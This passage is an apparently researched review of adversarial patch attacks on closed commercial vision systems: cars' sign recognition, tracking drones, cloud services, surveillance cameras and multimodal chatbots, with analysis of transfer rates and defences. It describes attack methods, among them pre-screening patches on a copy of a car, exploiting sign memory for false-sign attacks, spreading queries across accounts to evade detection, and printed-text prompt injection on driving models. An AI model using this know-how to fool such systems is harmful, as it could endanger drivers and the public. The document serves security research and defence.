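Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of $2.40 per thousand images for one commercial service in 2018. At that price, 100,000 queries would cost $240, and the three million queries used to find one Sparse-RS universal patch would cost $7,200. At $1 per thousand, the three million queries would cost $3,000. A determined attacker could afford any of these amounts.

These figures are for a service that returns a score for the target class on every image. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, an attack given only the top label needed about 230 times as many queries as one given all the scores. If the same ratio held for universal patches, one patch would cost about $1.7 million. The ratio was measured on faint changes to single images, so this is only a rough indication of how much the cost depends on what the service returns.

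Time is a better measure than money when the target takes its own photographs, as a security camera or a car does, because the attacker has to print each candidate patch and put it in front of the camera. At one photograph a minute, testing 100,000 candidates once each would take about 208 eight-hour days, and testing each in 30 scenes would take about 24 working years.

More time would not solve the problem either. Random search keeps a change only when the loss falls, and late in the search each change affects one pixel. Small shifts in light or camera position, like those between Biton and colleagues' photographs of an undisturbed scene, also alter the score and would often hide the effect of a one-pixel change. The search would then keep bad changes and reject good ones, unless the attacker averaged many photographs per candidate. Many such systems also don't show the score, so the attacker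 sees only whether a gate opened or a car braked.

Displaying candidate patches on a screen or projector would avoid printing them but would not remove the noise. It is more practical to search digitally on a model that accepts uploads and print only the finished patch. The patch then loses some effectiveness when printed, and if the camera uses a different model, the patch must also transfer to that model.

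### Starting from a transferred patch

The number of queries a hybrid attack saves depends on how well the surrogate's patch transfers. Croce and colleagues' transferred patches never produced their target class on ResNet, but such a patch can still help a search that uses the model's scores if it raises the target class from, say, 500th place to 20th.

A good starting patch should matter more when the service returns only labels, since the search gets no signal until some labels change. Transferred patches often cause errors on unseen convolutional classifiers, so an untargeted search could begin with one that already changes many labels. Croce and colleagues deliberately avoided surrogates, and Lapid and colleagues did not use the usual kind, so neither study measures how many queries this would save for universal patches.

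Some query attacks are already partly hybrid because they also use local data or models. *PatchAttack* builds its texture library from ImageNet's training images, and Lapid and colleagues use a GAN and a classifier, both trained on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues object that an attacker cannot normally obtain the target's whole training set. That is a fair objection to the texture library if the target was trained on private images, but attackers can often get public photographs of the same kinds of object.

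### Spotting a search in progress

A query attack leaves a record of repeated queries that a transferred patch does not. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* says that query attacks easily raise alarms, and Chen and colleagues mention defences that treat a long run of similar images as a sign of fraud. Croce and colleagues' universal search would be conspicuous to such a defence because it submits each photograph 10,000 times in a row, changing only the patch.

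Attackers can respond by using fewer queries, spreading them over several accounts, or making successive images less alike. Chen and colleagues want an efficient search partly so that they can use fewer queries. Making the images less alike weakens the search, because if the photographs change between two candidate patches, a lower loss may only mean that the model was easier to fool on the second set.

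A service that blocked every run of nearly identical images would also block honest customers whose fixed cameras send thousands of such frames. Neither paper reports how often these defences catch a search or raise a false alarm, so their protection is uncertain. There is better evidence for withholding scores, which almost completely stopped Patch-RS in the targeted test, though not DevoPatch, which was designed to use only labels.

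A defence can also deal with the finished patch, however it was found. *PatchCleanser* runs the classifier on copies of the picture with a mask in different places, at least one of which covers the whole patch. If the answers disagree, it adds a second mask to decide which answer to trust. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues proved that the answer stays correct for 62.1% of test pictures when the patch is a square covering at most 2% of the picture, whatever its pattern. The guarantee holds against an attacker with full access to the model, so it also covers any such patch found by queries or transfer. Croce and colleagues' universal patches cover 5% of the picture, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

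## Have transferred patches fooled commercial products?

Printed patterns made on surrogate models have fooled commercial products, but the results vary widely between products. In the largest test on cars, three published attacks for hiding road signs worked in only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. Later tests were much more successful at making cars report signs that were not there. The high success rates published for cloud services and commercial chatbots come from altered images, not from patches.

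A researcher who tests a closed product usually sees only its behaviour, such as a symbol on a dashboard. Other software processes the detector's output before it reaches the dashboard, so a patch can fool the detector in most video frames without changing what the driver sees. A patch has system-level success if it changes the product's behaviour, and model-level success if it changes the detector's output in single frames.

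### A phone app and a single car

Brown and colleagues optimised a toaster sticker on all five of their classifiers, printed it and tested it on Demitasse, a third-party phone app. It affected the app only when it filled more of the picture than it had in the photograph of the table. They suggest that the patch did worse than in their digital tests because they had not optimised it for printing. They do not report the number of trials, a success rate or a result for a printed photograph of a toaster. The test therefore shows that some transfer to an unknown commercial model is possible, but not how often it happens or how much of the drop in effectiveness came from printing.

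For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, researchers at the automotive supplier Harman trained classifiers on German speed-limit signs, then altered pictures of signs until a classifier identified them as showing a different limit. They added grey marks across the whole face of the sign, which can look like wear. They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool a car, so they screened them before printing any. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran a different classifier on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled that classifier in more than 90% of usable views, and the researchers chose by hand which of these to print.

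They then drove a car past the printed signs on a test track, for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, and read the sign-recognition output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and did so in almost every lap. The count includes signs that made the system freeze for about a minute. It excludes signs that the car ignored, although these would be successes for a hiding attack.

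The 40% success rate covers only signs that passed a screening that discarded more than nine in ten candidates. Even if the researchers had printed all 100 remaining signs, 40 successes would be under 3% of the original 1,500. That is not the transfer rate either, because some of the discarded signs might also have worked. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker with time to screen candidates can find signs that consistently fool one car. It provides little evidence about patches, because each alteration covered an entire sign and was designed only for that sign.

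### Four cars and thirty combinations

Before 2024, tests of printed attacks on commercial sign recognition usually involved one car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), reports the most thorough test since then. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who proposed the min-max rule.) It tested RP2, SIB and FTE, the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. All three put printed stickers on a real sign so that a detector misses it.

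None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time for RP2 (originally 63.5%), 84.5% for SIB (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (originally 98.8%). They were therefore about as strong as the originals on the surrogate, or stronger. They may still have transferred differently, because patches of similar strength on a surrogate can differ widely on other models.

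The researchers made each patch separately on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested the patches on four car models from 2023 or 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They list five car models without revealing which four they tested. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits and one recognises both, which gives five functions to attack. With three attacks and two surrogates for each function, there were 30 combinations, each run three times.

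A run counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. The timing differs because these cars show a new speed limit only as they pass the sign. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three.

| Attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
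|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | 18.9% | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | 46.1% | YOLOv5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | 46.1% | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | 89.8% | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | 89.8% | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks were on one car's stop-sign function, and they worked every time. The cars displayed every unaltered sign.

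The published transfer rates did not predict these results. FTE had by far the highest rate but failed in every test, although its original paper had reported fooling a commercial car. RP2 had the lowest rate but produced one of the two successes. RP2 worked only when made on Faster R-CNN and SIB only when made on YOLOv5, so neither surrogate was consistently better.

The test had no control with plain stickers. Four of the six patches failed on the same car and sign where the other two succeeded, so stickers alone do not seem to be enough to hide the sign. But the patches differ in shape and may cover different parts of the sign.

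A patch that worked half the time would fail three runs in a row one time in eight, so zero successes in three runs do not prove that a patch never works. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because the car has many chances to detect the sign in each drive. They add that three runs of all the signs took over two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a longer session. If the 30 combinations were independent, 2 successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 22%. The combinations share cars and patches, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the gap from 51.6% is too wide to be due to chance.

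The test conditions limit how far the result applies to ordinary roads. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cameras had much longer than usual to detect the sign. One advantage of the rooftop is that no map includes signs placed there, so the cars could not have relied on map data when a patch hid the sign.

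Each patch was also made for one type of sign, so none was universal. A universal patch presumably has a harder task, so it would probably do no better than the 6.67% on these cars at that speed.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. They counted sales for all five listed brands, though they tested only four, and assumed that every model from a brand uses the same system. Without the largest of the five brands, the share would be about 19%.

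### Why one sighting can be enough

Wang and colleagues traced the low success rate to what they call spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed that place, however long this takes.

To test for this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. In every run, Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there, and Car 1 did not. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after losing it.

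This memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, because a single detection is enough for the car to display the sign. A hiding attack must succeed whenever a detection could enter the memory, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once.

If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, a hiding patch that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds at all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A patch that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each chance succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. On the usual measure, which averages over frames, the hiding patch would score nine times higher.

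Wang and colleagues turn this into two scores, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^{\,i}_{\text{HA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f^{\,i}_{\text{AA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from which the car normally detects the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the minimum time a sign must be in view for the system to store it. The system therefore has $d/(vt)$ chances to store a sign during the approach. Researchers divide the distance into $n$ stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch $i$, written $f^{\,i}_{\text{HA}}$ or $f^{\,i}_{\text{AA}}$. The exponent is each stretch's share of the chances.

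They printed the three attacks, photographed them outdoors at up to 30 metres and ran open detectors on the photographs. The table gives the percentage success rate at hiding a stop sign for each attack's original surrogate and for six unseen detectors. The system-level figures are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | Surrogate, frame average | Surrogate, SysHA | Unseen detectors, frame average | Unseen detectors, SysHA |
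|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

Poor performance over one range of distances is enough to ruin an attack. RP2 hid the sign from its surrogate in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The effect of a single weak range also helps explain why RP2 and FTE score higher on unseen detectors than on their own surrogates. The figures for unseen detectors are means over six models, and one or two very vulnerable models can keep the mean above 10%.

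On unseen detectors, SIB's appearing attack had a SysAA of 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack. Accounting for memory can also change how much an improvement to an attack matters. A design meant to make false signs work at more distances raised RP2's frame-level success by 22%, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

The scores depend heavily on $t$, which only the manufacturers know. The experiments show only that a one-second sighting is long enough. For RP2 on its surrogate at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if $t$ is one second and about 2% if it is half a second.

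Independence is an even stronger assumption. Successive views of a sign are much alike, so a patch that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If each patch in the ten-chance example either worked for the whole approach or not at all, the hiding patch would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing patch 10%. The true rate should lie between 35% and 90% for the hiding patch and between 10% and 65% for the appearing patch, so SysHA probably understates hiding attacks and SysAA probably overstates appearing ones.

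### Does memory explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason the attacks failed on the cars. They note that the average SysHA of 12.6% on unseen detectors is close to the 6.67% they measured on real ones.

The results for individual cars do not support this explanation. Car 1 has no such memory, so it should have been the easiest to fool, but all 18 runs against it failed. Car 2 has the memory, and it was the only car that any attack fooled. It resisted every attack on its speed-limit function, which uses the same kind of memory. One car without the memory is not enough to rule out the explanation, and Car 1 may have a better detector.

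The explanation could still partly hold because of the scoring rule, which counted a run as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign before passing it. If a brief display counted, one detection would defeat a hiding attack even on a car that forgot the sign at once. The rule would then have had the same effect as memory, and Car 1 would not have been easier to fool.

The match between 12.6% and 6.67% is probably a coincidence, because the 12.6% applies to speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The car tests were run at 5 mph, at which a 30-metre approach takes about 13 seconds. If a patch hid the sign in 39% of frames (the average on the unseen detectors) at every distance, its SysHA would be about three in a million, even with $t$ at a full second. By the same formula, a patch would have to hide the sign about 98% of the time to have an even chance of succeeding in all three of three runs.

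The two successful patches must therefore have hidden the stop sign from Car 2 almost completely, or else the chances were far from independent. Either way, the differences between the cars' detectors seem to matter more than the memory. Wang and colleagues offer possible reasons why a commercial system might be more vulnerable than a research model. Manufacturers may tune detectors to avoid false alarms, may be slow to adopt newer designs, and may set the accuracy separately for each type of sign. Deciding between these explanations would require the detector's output in each frame, which the cars do not show.

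### False signs on production cars

If one false detection is enough, commercial cars should be easier to fool with appearing attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to generate a picture that a detector classifies as a road sign but most people do not. They optimised the pictures on YOLOv5. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 30-combination test.

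One of the cars did not recognise stop signs, so the researchers used a 5 km/h speed limit sign for it and a "Children Crossing" sign for another car. They placed the printed picture in front of the car or to the side and drove past it ten times in each arrangement, clearing the car's memory between runs. A person in the back seat watched the car's displays for the sign. It appeared in 97% of runs, which would mean one failure in 30 or 40 runs. All runs took place on one sunny afternoon, and the researchers do not name the cars.

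This result is much better than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, but the two tests differ in more than the attack's goal. DiffSign also transfers unusually well in frame-level tests. In digital tests with stop signs, it succeeded on an average of 82.7% of images across eight detectors, with a low of 42.0% on DETR. SIB's appearing attack succeeded on 98.6% of images with its own surrogate, YOLOv3, but on only 0.5% to 20.4% with the other seven detectors.

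DiffSign's pictures may transfer well because they resemble signs. Ma and colleagues found that 21% of survey respondents thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. When they removed the text from the description given to the image generator, few people recognised the result as a stop sign, but the detector still did in 82% of cases. Any sign detector is likely to use shape and colour, so a picture that keeps them needs to exploit fewer quirks of the surrogate model.

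Optimisation still matters, since digital success fell to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed limits without the part of the method that targets the detector. The researchers did not repeat this control on the cars, where an unoptimised picture with the right shape and colours might do better or worse.

Some systems need more than one false detection before they act. Ma and colleagues also tested whether false stop signs would make a simulated car stop. DiffSign stopped the car in all ten runs, while three comparison attacks never did. SIB's poster fooled the detector only at close range, which left the car too little time to respond.

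*Dynamic Deception* (2026) reports a similar gap for SimLingo, a research driving agent. A pedestrian displayed a picture of a camellia with a patch hidden in it. On the surrogate, YOLOv5, the picture succeeded 32.57% of the time with the patch and 0.66% without it. SimLingo reported too many stop signs, but the car never stopped for one. SimLingo also reported too many when the picture had no patch, so the optimised pattern does not account for the whole effect.

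### Drones that follow people

Some consumer drones follow and film a chosen person. The software draws a box around the person in each frame and steers the drone to keep the box the same size. If a pattern makes the box shrink, the software responds as though the person had moved away and steers the drone closer. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed such patterns on umbrellas.

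The researchers tested the umbrellas on three consumer drones from two makers without access to the drones' software. They report that the attack pulled the drones closer and that their demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed. This is good evidence that a pattern made on open models can change the behaviour of closed products, because the researchers measured the drones' movements rather than a detector's output.

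The researchers' tests on four open tracking models suggest that the optimised pattern may not be the main cause. They scored each pattern by how far and how often it shrank the tracking box. With a technique that keeps pulling the drone in as it approaches, patterns averaged 53.6% on the models they were made on and 4.0% on other models. Without it, the averages were 33.9% and 13.1%. The pattern that transferred best looked like a standing person.

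A plain photograph of the person being followed, printed on the umbrella, scored 36.0% on average over the four models. It needed no surrogate, so its score can be compared with the transferred pattern's 13.1%. However, Xie and colleagues chose the size at which the photograph worked best, and its score fell to 12.6% with a different person in a different place. Still, for someone who knows they are being followed, a picture of themselves may be a stronger attack on an unknown drone than a transferred pattern.

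System-level success again depends on more than the frame-level score. In ground tests with full access to the tracking model, Xie and colleagues measured how close the umbrella brought a drone. Patterns made without the progressive technique never brought it within half a metre, while those made with it always did, from each of seven starting distances. But the progressive patterns transferred worst, so Xie and colleagues describe a trade-off between pulling a drone all the way in and working on a drone whose software is unknown.

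### Cloud services

Cloud image services are easier to test than cars because anyone can upload pictures. *S⁴ST* (2024) reports one of the larger tests of pure transfer, on services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu. The test used 100 altered photographs for each of five target labels, or 500 images per service. On average, the services returned the target label for 69.6% of images with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 91.7% with an ensemble. Unaltered photographs never produced the target label on Baidu's service, so the alterations caused the errors there.

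These rates are far higher than those for targeted patches on unseen classifiers, but the task was easier. Each alteration had to work on only one photograph. An attack also counted as a success if the target, or a word the researchers had listed as equivalent, appeared anywhere among the labels returned. A program that acted only on the top label would be fooled less often.

Attacks that query the target can also work on commercial services. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes one that lowered the scores Google Cloud Vision and AWS Rekognition gave to the correct label, sometimes to zero. This confirms that some services return enough information to guide such an attack. However, the attack altered pictures individually and used no patch, and the paper presents the commercial results as examples, not as a success rate.

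### Surveillance cameras

Titles can suggest that researchers tested a closed surveillance product when they did not. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) used a commercial camera to film people in lifts, streets, rooms and shopping centres, but the detectors it attacked were models the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. The realistic footage is useful for judging whether a pattern survives filming, but it doesn't show how a vendor's own software would respond. There seems to be no published test of a transferred universal patch on a closed surveillance product that included a control patch of the same size.

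### Commercial multimodal models

Most recent attacks on closed products target commercial chatbots that accept pictures. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The researchers altered images so that the models described content the attacker chose, and they show similar failures in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0. This is strong evidence that attacks transfer to closed models, but weak evidence about patches, because the alterations are hard to see and cover the picture. Newer models have since replaced the models tested, and the result may not hold for them.

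One perturbation that works on any picture is closer to a universal patch. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier attacks on closed models mostly had to be computed again for each picture. Its universal attack raised the success rate on new images by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0 over the strongest earlier universal method. These are gains over another attack, so they don't show how often the perturbation succeeds.

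These difficulties also apply to universal patches. An attack on one picture can use details of that picture to steer the model towards the target, but a universal perturbation has to ignore them. Its result also depends heavily on where the optimisation starts. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) adds that earlier attacks on multimodal models overfit their surrogates because they target only the last layer's representation, which weakens transfer.

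*PhysPatch* (2025) is more relevant here because it proposes a confined, printable patch meant to transfer between driving systems built on multimodal models. SimLingo's false stop signs show that even a high success rate on such a model would not establish whether a car using the model would brake or turn.

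## What does weak transfer imply about the threat to closed systems?

Weak transfer means someone who prints one patch and puts it in front of an unfamiliar product will usually fail. It protects less against someone who can first test many patches on their own copy of the product, because the two hiding patches that fooled a commercial car did so on every run. Nobody knows how often people attempt such attacks. Two reviews of real attacks found no crime or accident caused by a patch, but successful attacks could easily go unnoticed.

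### The reassuring reading and the worried one

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations can manage this risk without hardening their models. Hardened ("robust") models make more everyday mistakes, so the question is whether the attacks they stop are worth it. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks and $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the hardened model makes only its usual errors on attacks, and that all errors cost the same. Hardening then pays off only if

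$$z < pA$$

If accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacked, the hardened model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If weak transfer means that only 6.67% of attacks succeed, as in the test of patches meant to hide cars, this limit falls to about 0.06 points.

The limit depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the limit rises from 0.06 points to about 3.2. Even at that cost, it falls to almost nothing if attacks make up one input in a million instead of one in a hundred. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. $p$ is harder to find than the costs, and nobody has measured it for patches.

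They also argue that retraining makes an attack expire and that an obvious patch draws attention. For example, a printed hat sticker that inhibits face recognition worked much less well on other recognition models, and any guard who sees it will know that the wearer is hiding something. They make the same objection to conspicuous patterned clothing. The point about attention is convincing where a person is watching. Retraining is a less reliable defence, since most of Wu and colleagues' patches still worked well on a copy of their surrogate retrained from scratch.

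In the same paper, Raff and colleagues concede that many vision systems start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which makes some of their details easy to guess. They consider attacks by people with limited access realistic, and they see a special risk for governments, banks and companies whose models other products depend on. They also expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in.

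Wang and colleagues, who ran the 30-combination test on cars, think existing hiding attacks are unlikely to affect commercial sign recognition in general, but they found one product more vulnerable than research models. They describe printed patches as cheap and easy to deploy. They also suggest that carmakers' long development cycles may leave older detector designs on the road, giving attackers more time to use a patch that works.

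Alvaro Cardenas, a security researcher at UC Santa Cruz, argues in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* that researchers should anticipate misuse. His group's attack uses printed signs whose words a vision-language model mistakes for instructions. It succeeded in 81.8% of tests on a research driving system. This supports the general worry about cheap printed attacks, but it provides little evidence about whether optimised patterns transfer.

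Complete systems can also gain some protection by storing the signs they detect and cross-checking them against other sources. Three of the four cars stored signs, but this protects only against hiding attacks and makes false signs easier to plant. Cross-checking seems to be rare. Of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States, 13 offer sign recognition, and for 12 of these Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the system combines the camera with maps or any other source.

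### Can an attacker simply try again?

In the car tests, each of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign gave the same result in all three of its runs, so the six successes in 90 runs came from just two combinations. If the six successes had fallen at random among the runs, the chance of this pattern would be less than one in a million (435 of about 623 million possible arrangements). Ten independent attempts, each with a 6.67% chance of success, would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9333¹⁰, or about 50%. But these results suggest that driving past the same patch again adds almost nothing to the chance of success, at least in the same place and light.

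Trying a different patch should help more, but how much more is unclear. Two of the six patches tested on Car 2's stop-sign function succeeded, while all 24 patch tests on the other four functions failed. Some products may be vulnerable and others not, but the clustering could also be luck, since two successes placed at random among the 30 patch-function combinations would land on the same function about 17% of the time. The table compares three assumptions that fit the overall success rate of 6.67%.

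| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|
| Every try is independent | 50% |
| The same patch each time, with a fixed result for each car and sign | 6.67% |
| Ten different patches, where one function in five is vulnerable and a third of patches fool it | 20% |

Under the last assumption, no number of patches would raise the chance above 20%, because four functions in five would resist them all.

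Because a patch's results on a given car model are consistent, blindly repeating a failed patch is no use, but an attacker can test patches in advance. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented their cars and needed a little over two hours per car for 42 runs, or about three minutes each. Someone with access to the same model could try ten patches in half an hour and discard the failures. A patch that passed would probably keep working on that model until its software changed. Harman's researchers similarly screened altered signs on a television before printing any. The number of queries needed, which made a search through a camera look hopeless, matters much less here, because the attacker makes the patches on a surrogate and uses the car only to choose among them.

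The threat also depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants to fool one particular car needs the patch to work on that model. Every passing car encounters a patch on a public sign, so the patch could fail on most car models and still affect drivers of one popular model all day.

Testing more patches on each product would settle most of this. If one patch in ten could fool a product, all six patches would still fail 53% of the time, so six failures are weak evidence that the product is safe. Thirty patches would all fail only 4% of the time. Thirty runs of every combination would take at least ten hours per car, but one run each of 30 different patches would take about an hour and a half, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that testing more patches is more informative than repeating runs. Ideally, a study would test the same 30 patches on ten or more products, repeat some runs on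 other days, and include plain stickers of the same shape as a control. The results for individual runs would then show how much of the variation comes from the product, the sign, the patch and the day.

### Do real attackers use patches?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers on AI systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples of any kind.

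They then asked a security company for the web pages that had confused its deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone there were about 9,000. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small set of the others, the researchers found tricks that attackers have known for decades. A later study, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reproduces the counts for 100 such pages, of which 25 changed the style of the company's name, 13 left out the logo and 11 stretched it.

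Apruzzese and colleagues' explanation is that an attacker will choose the working method that takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing, and needed 320 and 608 queries. The same probably applies to road signs, because anyone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can remove it. A patch makes more sense for someone who needs a machine to fail without alarming people, or who wants to avoid automated surveillance.

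Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The only patch among them was a sticker that researchers put on a hat. The clearest crime needed no adversarial pattern. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition and defraud a Chinese government tax office of $77 million.

How much the absence of reports shows depends on how often someone would notice an attack, recognise its cause and report it. A successful hiding attack causes a missed detection, which looks like an ordinary error or goes unnoticed. If only one attack in 100 led to a public report, there would be a 90% chance of no reports after ten attacks, but less than a 1% chance after 500. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence against widespread use but very weak evidence against occasional use. On whether real attackers compute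 gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) adds that even with the phishing pages in hand, certainty about the method would require asking the attacker.

The closest thing to use outside research came in August 2026, when security specialist Bill Swearingen showed a Toyota Yaris covered in computer-generated patterns at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas. According to his presentation, a camera from Flock Safety, whose cameras many American police agencies use, recorded no vehicle when the car drove past. Virgilio's *Elude le telecamere di sorveglianza con un trucco assurdo* describes the patterned car as a test of the technology's limits, not a product for drivers who want to escape fines. Swearingen's project, noRecognition, does sell patterned clothing, and its Kickstarter campaign raised over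 $40,000 against a goal of $5,000.

Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports his claim that the patterns defeated 11 open-source algorithms and can therefore also fool Flock's cameras, Axon's body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. The evidence for this transfer is thin. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* says the public demonstration was one test on one Flock camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. The project admits that no single pattern fools all 11 models. The demonstration also needs a control, such as the same Yaris without the wrap. Jalopnik mentions a Californian town whose Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, so a single failure may have nothing to do with the pattern, though reading a plate is harder than detecting a car. The wrap also covers far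 more of the car than a patch would.

### A failed transfer is poor evidence for a defence

A model's vulnerability to patches of a given size is the damage that the worst such patch can do. A transferred patch does at most that much damage, so its effect is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. A successful transfer proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker chose a poor surrogate.

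This makes transfer tests especially misleading for judging defences. Hardening can make a model less like the surrogate without making it much harder to attack directly. For example, Metzen and colleagues' two hardened classifiers differed clearly under transferred patches but did equally badly under the strongest attack.

Pintor and colleagues built ImageNet-Patch for quick transfer tests, yet they write that the only way to assess a system's robustness to patches is to make patches for that system.

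Zheng and colleagues wanted their benchmark of 11 defences to measure the worst case, so they made each patch with full access to the detector it would attack. Even with full access, the choice of attack matters. Averaged over all the hiding attacks and detectors, the three best defences each had an average precision for people of about 76, compared with 31 without a defence. In their worst combinations of attack and detector, NutNet scored 56, NAPGuard 47 and PAD 41.

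An attacker who knows the defence can do better still. Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, but hardly affected another, PAD. They explain PAD's resistance partly by the difficulty of computing useful gradients through the large model it contains. If so, PAD may have stopped this method of attack but not every patch, and a query-based attack might still find one that works. Testing with full access to the model gives a tighter bound on the damage a patch can do than testing transfer, but it is still a lower bound. For example, Yan and colleagues' ensemble patch did more damage to three held-out detectors than patches made directly on them.

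How well a defence must work to protect a whole car depends on the attack. Wang and colleagues point out that, in a car that remembers signs, a defence against hiding has to restore the detection only once during the approach, while a defence against false signs has to work every time. A defence that stops 90% of attacks on single frames could therefore be excellent against hiding but inadequate against false signs.

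### Disclosure, rules and standards

Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results, including the maker of the one that two patches fooled. They did not name the cars because of an agreement with the makers. Private disclosure gives the maker a chance to fix the fault, but owners can't tell whether their car has it, and other researchers can't check whether a later version still does. Swearingen, by contrast, keeps his strongest patterns secret to stop camera operators from retraining their models on them.

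For organisations at high risk, Raff and colleagues recommend listing the models in use and the plausible attacks on each, hardening the models most at risk, and changing the surrounding process so that a fooled model does less harm. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If a check of 300 predictions found no attacks, attacks would probably make up less than 1% of all predictions. Such checks would help to estimate $p$ for a busy online service, but they would miss a single patch on a road sign.

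Legal duties on makers are general. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems must address, where appropriate, once its duties take effect, but it sets no minimum standard for resisting patches. Cars fall largely outside that article because the Act leaves them to vehicle approval law. Under that law, UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to run a certified process for managing cybersecurity risks but does not prescribe a test with printed patches. The United States, where Wang and colleagues ran their test, does not apply that regulation.

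Raff and colleagues say that current laws offer some recourse against adversarial attacks but no clear answers on liability. In the Czech Republic, according to Centrum.cz, no rule directly bans an adversarial wrap on a car. The owner has to register a change of colour within ten days and keep the number plate readable, and any film on the windscreen has to let through at least 75% of the light.
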